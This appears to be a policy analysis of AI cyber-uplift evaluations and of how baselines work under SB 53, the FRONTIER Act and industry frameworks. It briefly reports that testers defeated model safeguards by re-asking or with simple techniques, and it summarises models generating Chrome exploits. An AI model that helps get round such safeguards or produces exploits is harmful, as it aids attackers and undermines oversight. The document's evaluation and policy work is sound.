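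The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers, who could usually get around DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again.

Later results vary with the model and the test. A joint evaluation by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still did better than GLM-5.2. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, lags by six to seven months on an index of cyber tests compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

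The gap can be much smaller in exploit writing. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recent Chrome flaw and combined that flaw with a second known one to make a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40.

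*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting unrestricted models as dangerous. But its account could also help it defend its own products, because any closed-model developer could now argue that an attacker it refused would simply use GLM-5.3.

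California's exclusion doesn't support that argument, but Connecticut's may, because its wording might let a developer cite another company's model. The FRONTIER Act's assistance trigger might support it too, since the trigger doesn't expressly rule out other models as public sources. If they do count, the release of a model such as GLM-5.3 could mean that many kinds of help with exploits no longer meet the trigger.

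Even in California, the restriction on sources applies only to the exclusion, not to the phrase "materially contribute". A developer could therefore concede that its model's exploit was not public information and still argue that the attacker would have got an equally good one from GLM-5.3. A regulator could answer that this argument would bring rival models back into the law after the legislature deliberately kept them out.

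Negligence cases partly support the regulator's argument. If two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, courts generally don't let one person escape responsibility by blaming the other. The comparison is imperfect because both fires reached the house, whereas the attacker never used GLM-5.3. The regulator's argument seems stronger when a developer assesses risk in advance. If every developer could cite the others' models, they might all conclude that none of them contributed to a risk they had created together.

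### What developers compare their models with

Developers make most of these choices first. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that the members' frameworks mostly share two concerns. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can carry out a complete attack by itself.

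The report accepts that nobody has settled what "significant" help means, so each developer has to use its own judgement. It recommends testing whether a model performs important tasks, such as finding zero-days or writing complex malware, significantly better than "other available baseline resources". It doesn't specify whether those resources include other AI models. It gives search engines as one possible comparison for controlled trials.

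According to the report, a developer should combine several kinds of evidence because each has flaws. A model may have seen the answers to a public hacking challenge during training, for example, and a simulated network usually has no one defending it. Developers also give their models different tools and instructions in these tests, which makes their results hard to compare. The report leaves open how to treat help that makes many novices slightly more dangerous, as opposed to help that lets one attacker cause a disaster.

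In its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models (AI 800-1), NIST asks developers to consider what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. The draft includes an appendix on cyber misuse. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a level at which uplift becomes unacceptable.

The next table compares the members' cyber thresholds as Frontier Model Forum recorded them in January 2026. Companies revise these documents often.

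| Company | What the threshold measures | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | None named, although "enhance" implies one |
| OpenAI | At the "High" level, removing existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations; at "Critical", attacking hardened systems by itself | "Existing" implies one at the "High" level; none at "Critical" |
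| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None named, although "uplift" and "additional" imply one |
| Meta | Outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | None; one threshold compares the model's speed with that of defenders |
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Publicly available research and tools |

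Only Amazon's threshold expressly discounts what is public, but the test is what a person could do with public tools, not whether the information itself is public. A model that taught a student to combine published techniques might therefore cross Amazon's threshold without giving the student any unpublished facts.

The OpenAI and Meta thresholds that measure what a model can do alone leave little room for arguments about public information. On this point they are consistent with the narrower interpretation of SB 53's exclusion, under which the exclusion doesn't cover an attack the model carries out itself.

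### Who decides under the laws

Under SB 53, the developer decides first, since its own framework sets the baseline and the amount of uplift it considers serious. The Attorney General could sue a company that promised to compare its model with internet searches and then used a rival's model instead. A suit would be much harder if the company had openly chosen the rival's model as its baseline, especially since SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

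A company could also commit in its framework to more than SB 53 requires. If it promises safeguards for any model that reaches a certain cyber capability, the Attorney General could argue that it must keep the promise even where the exclusion would cover some of the model's outputs. The company could answer that SB 53 defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General can't use the law to enforce promises about anything else.

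The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders a larger role. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could include a common baseline. Without one, two licensed assessors could examine the same model and honestly report uplifts of 25 and 35 points. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to judge the risk before suspending a model, and the developer would probably challenge that judgement in court.

Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether the attacker in a past attack needed the model, but uplift is measured across a group of attackers. In the example, 400 people succeeded with the frontier model, and about 50 of them would have succeeded with the internet alone. If the model made no one less likely to succeed, the chance that a particular successful attacker needed it is 350 out of 400, or 87.5 percent. If the comparison is with the older open-weight model instead, the chance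 is 62.5 percent.

Either figure would meet the usual standard in American civil cases, that a claim must be more likely true than not. But if the open-weight model's success rate rose from 15 to 25 percent, the chance would fall to 37.5 percent, and the developer could win by persuading the court to use that baseline. American courts have sometimes reasoned this way in cases about toxic chemicals, though they would probably also consider evidence about the attacker's skills and attempts before using the model.

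No regulator appears to have publicly applied the exclusion to a model. AISI and its American counterpart have tested how well models can attack computer systems, but their published evaluations do not determine whether a model's output is public information under a state law. Outsiders also cannot easily see when a developer relies on the exclusion, because SB 53 lets the developer leave an excluded risk out of its assessment. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. These reports would be most useful if developers also had to name the baseline and give the success rates, time and cost on both sides of the comparison.
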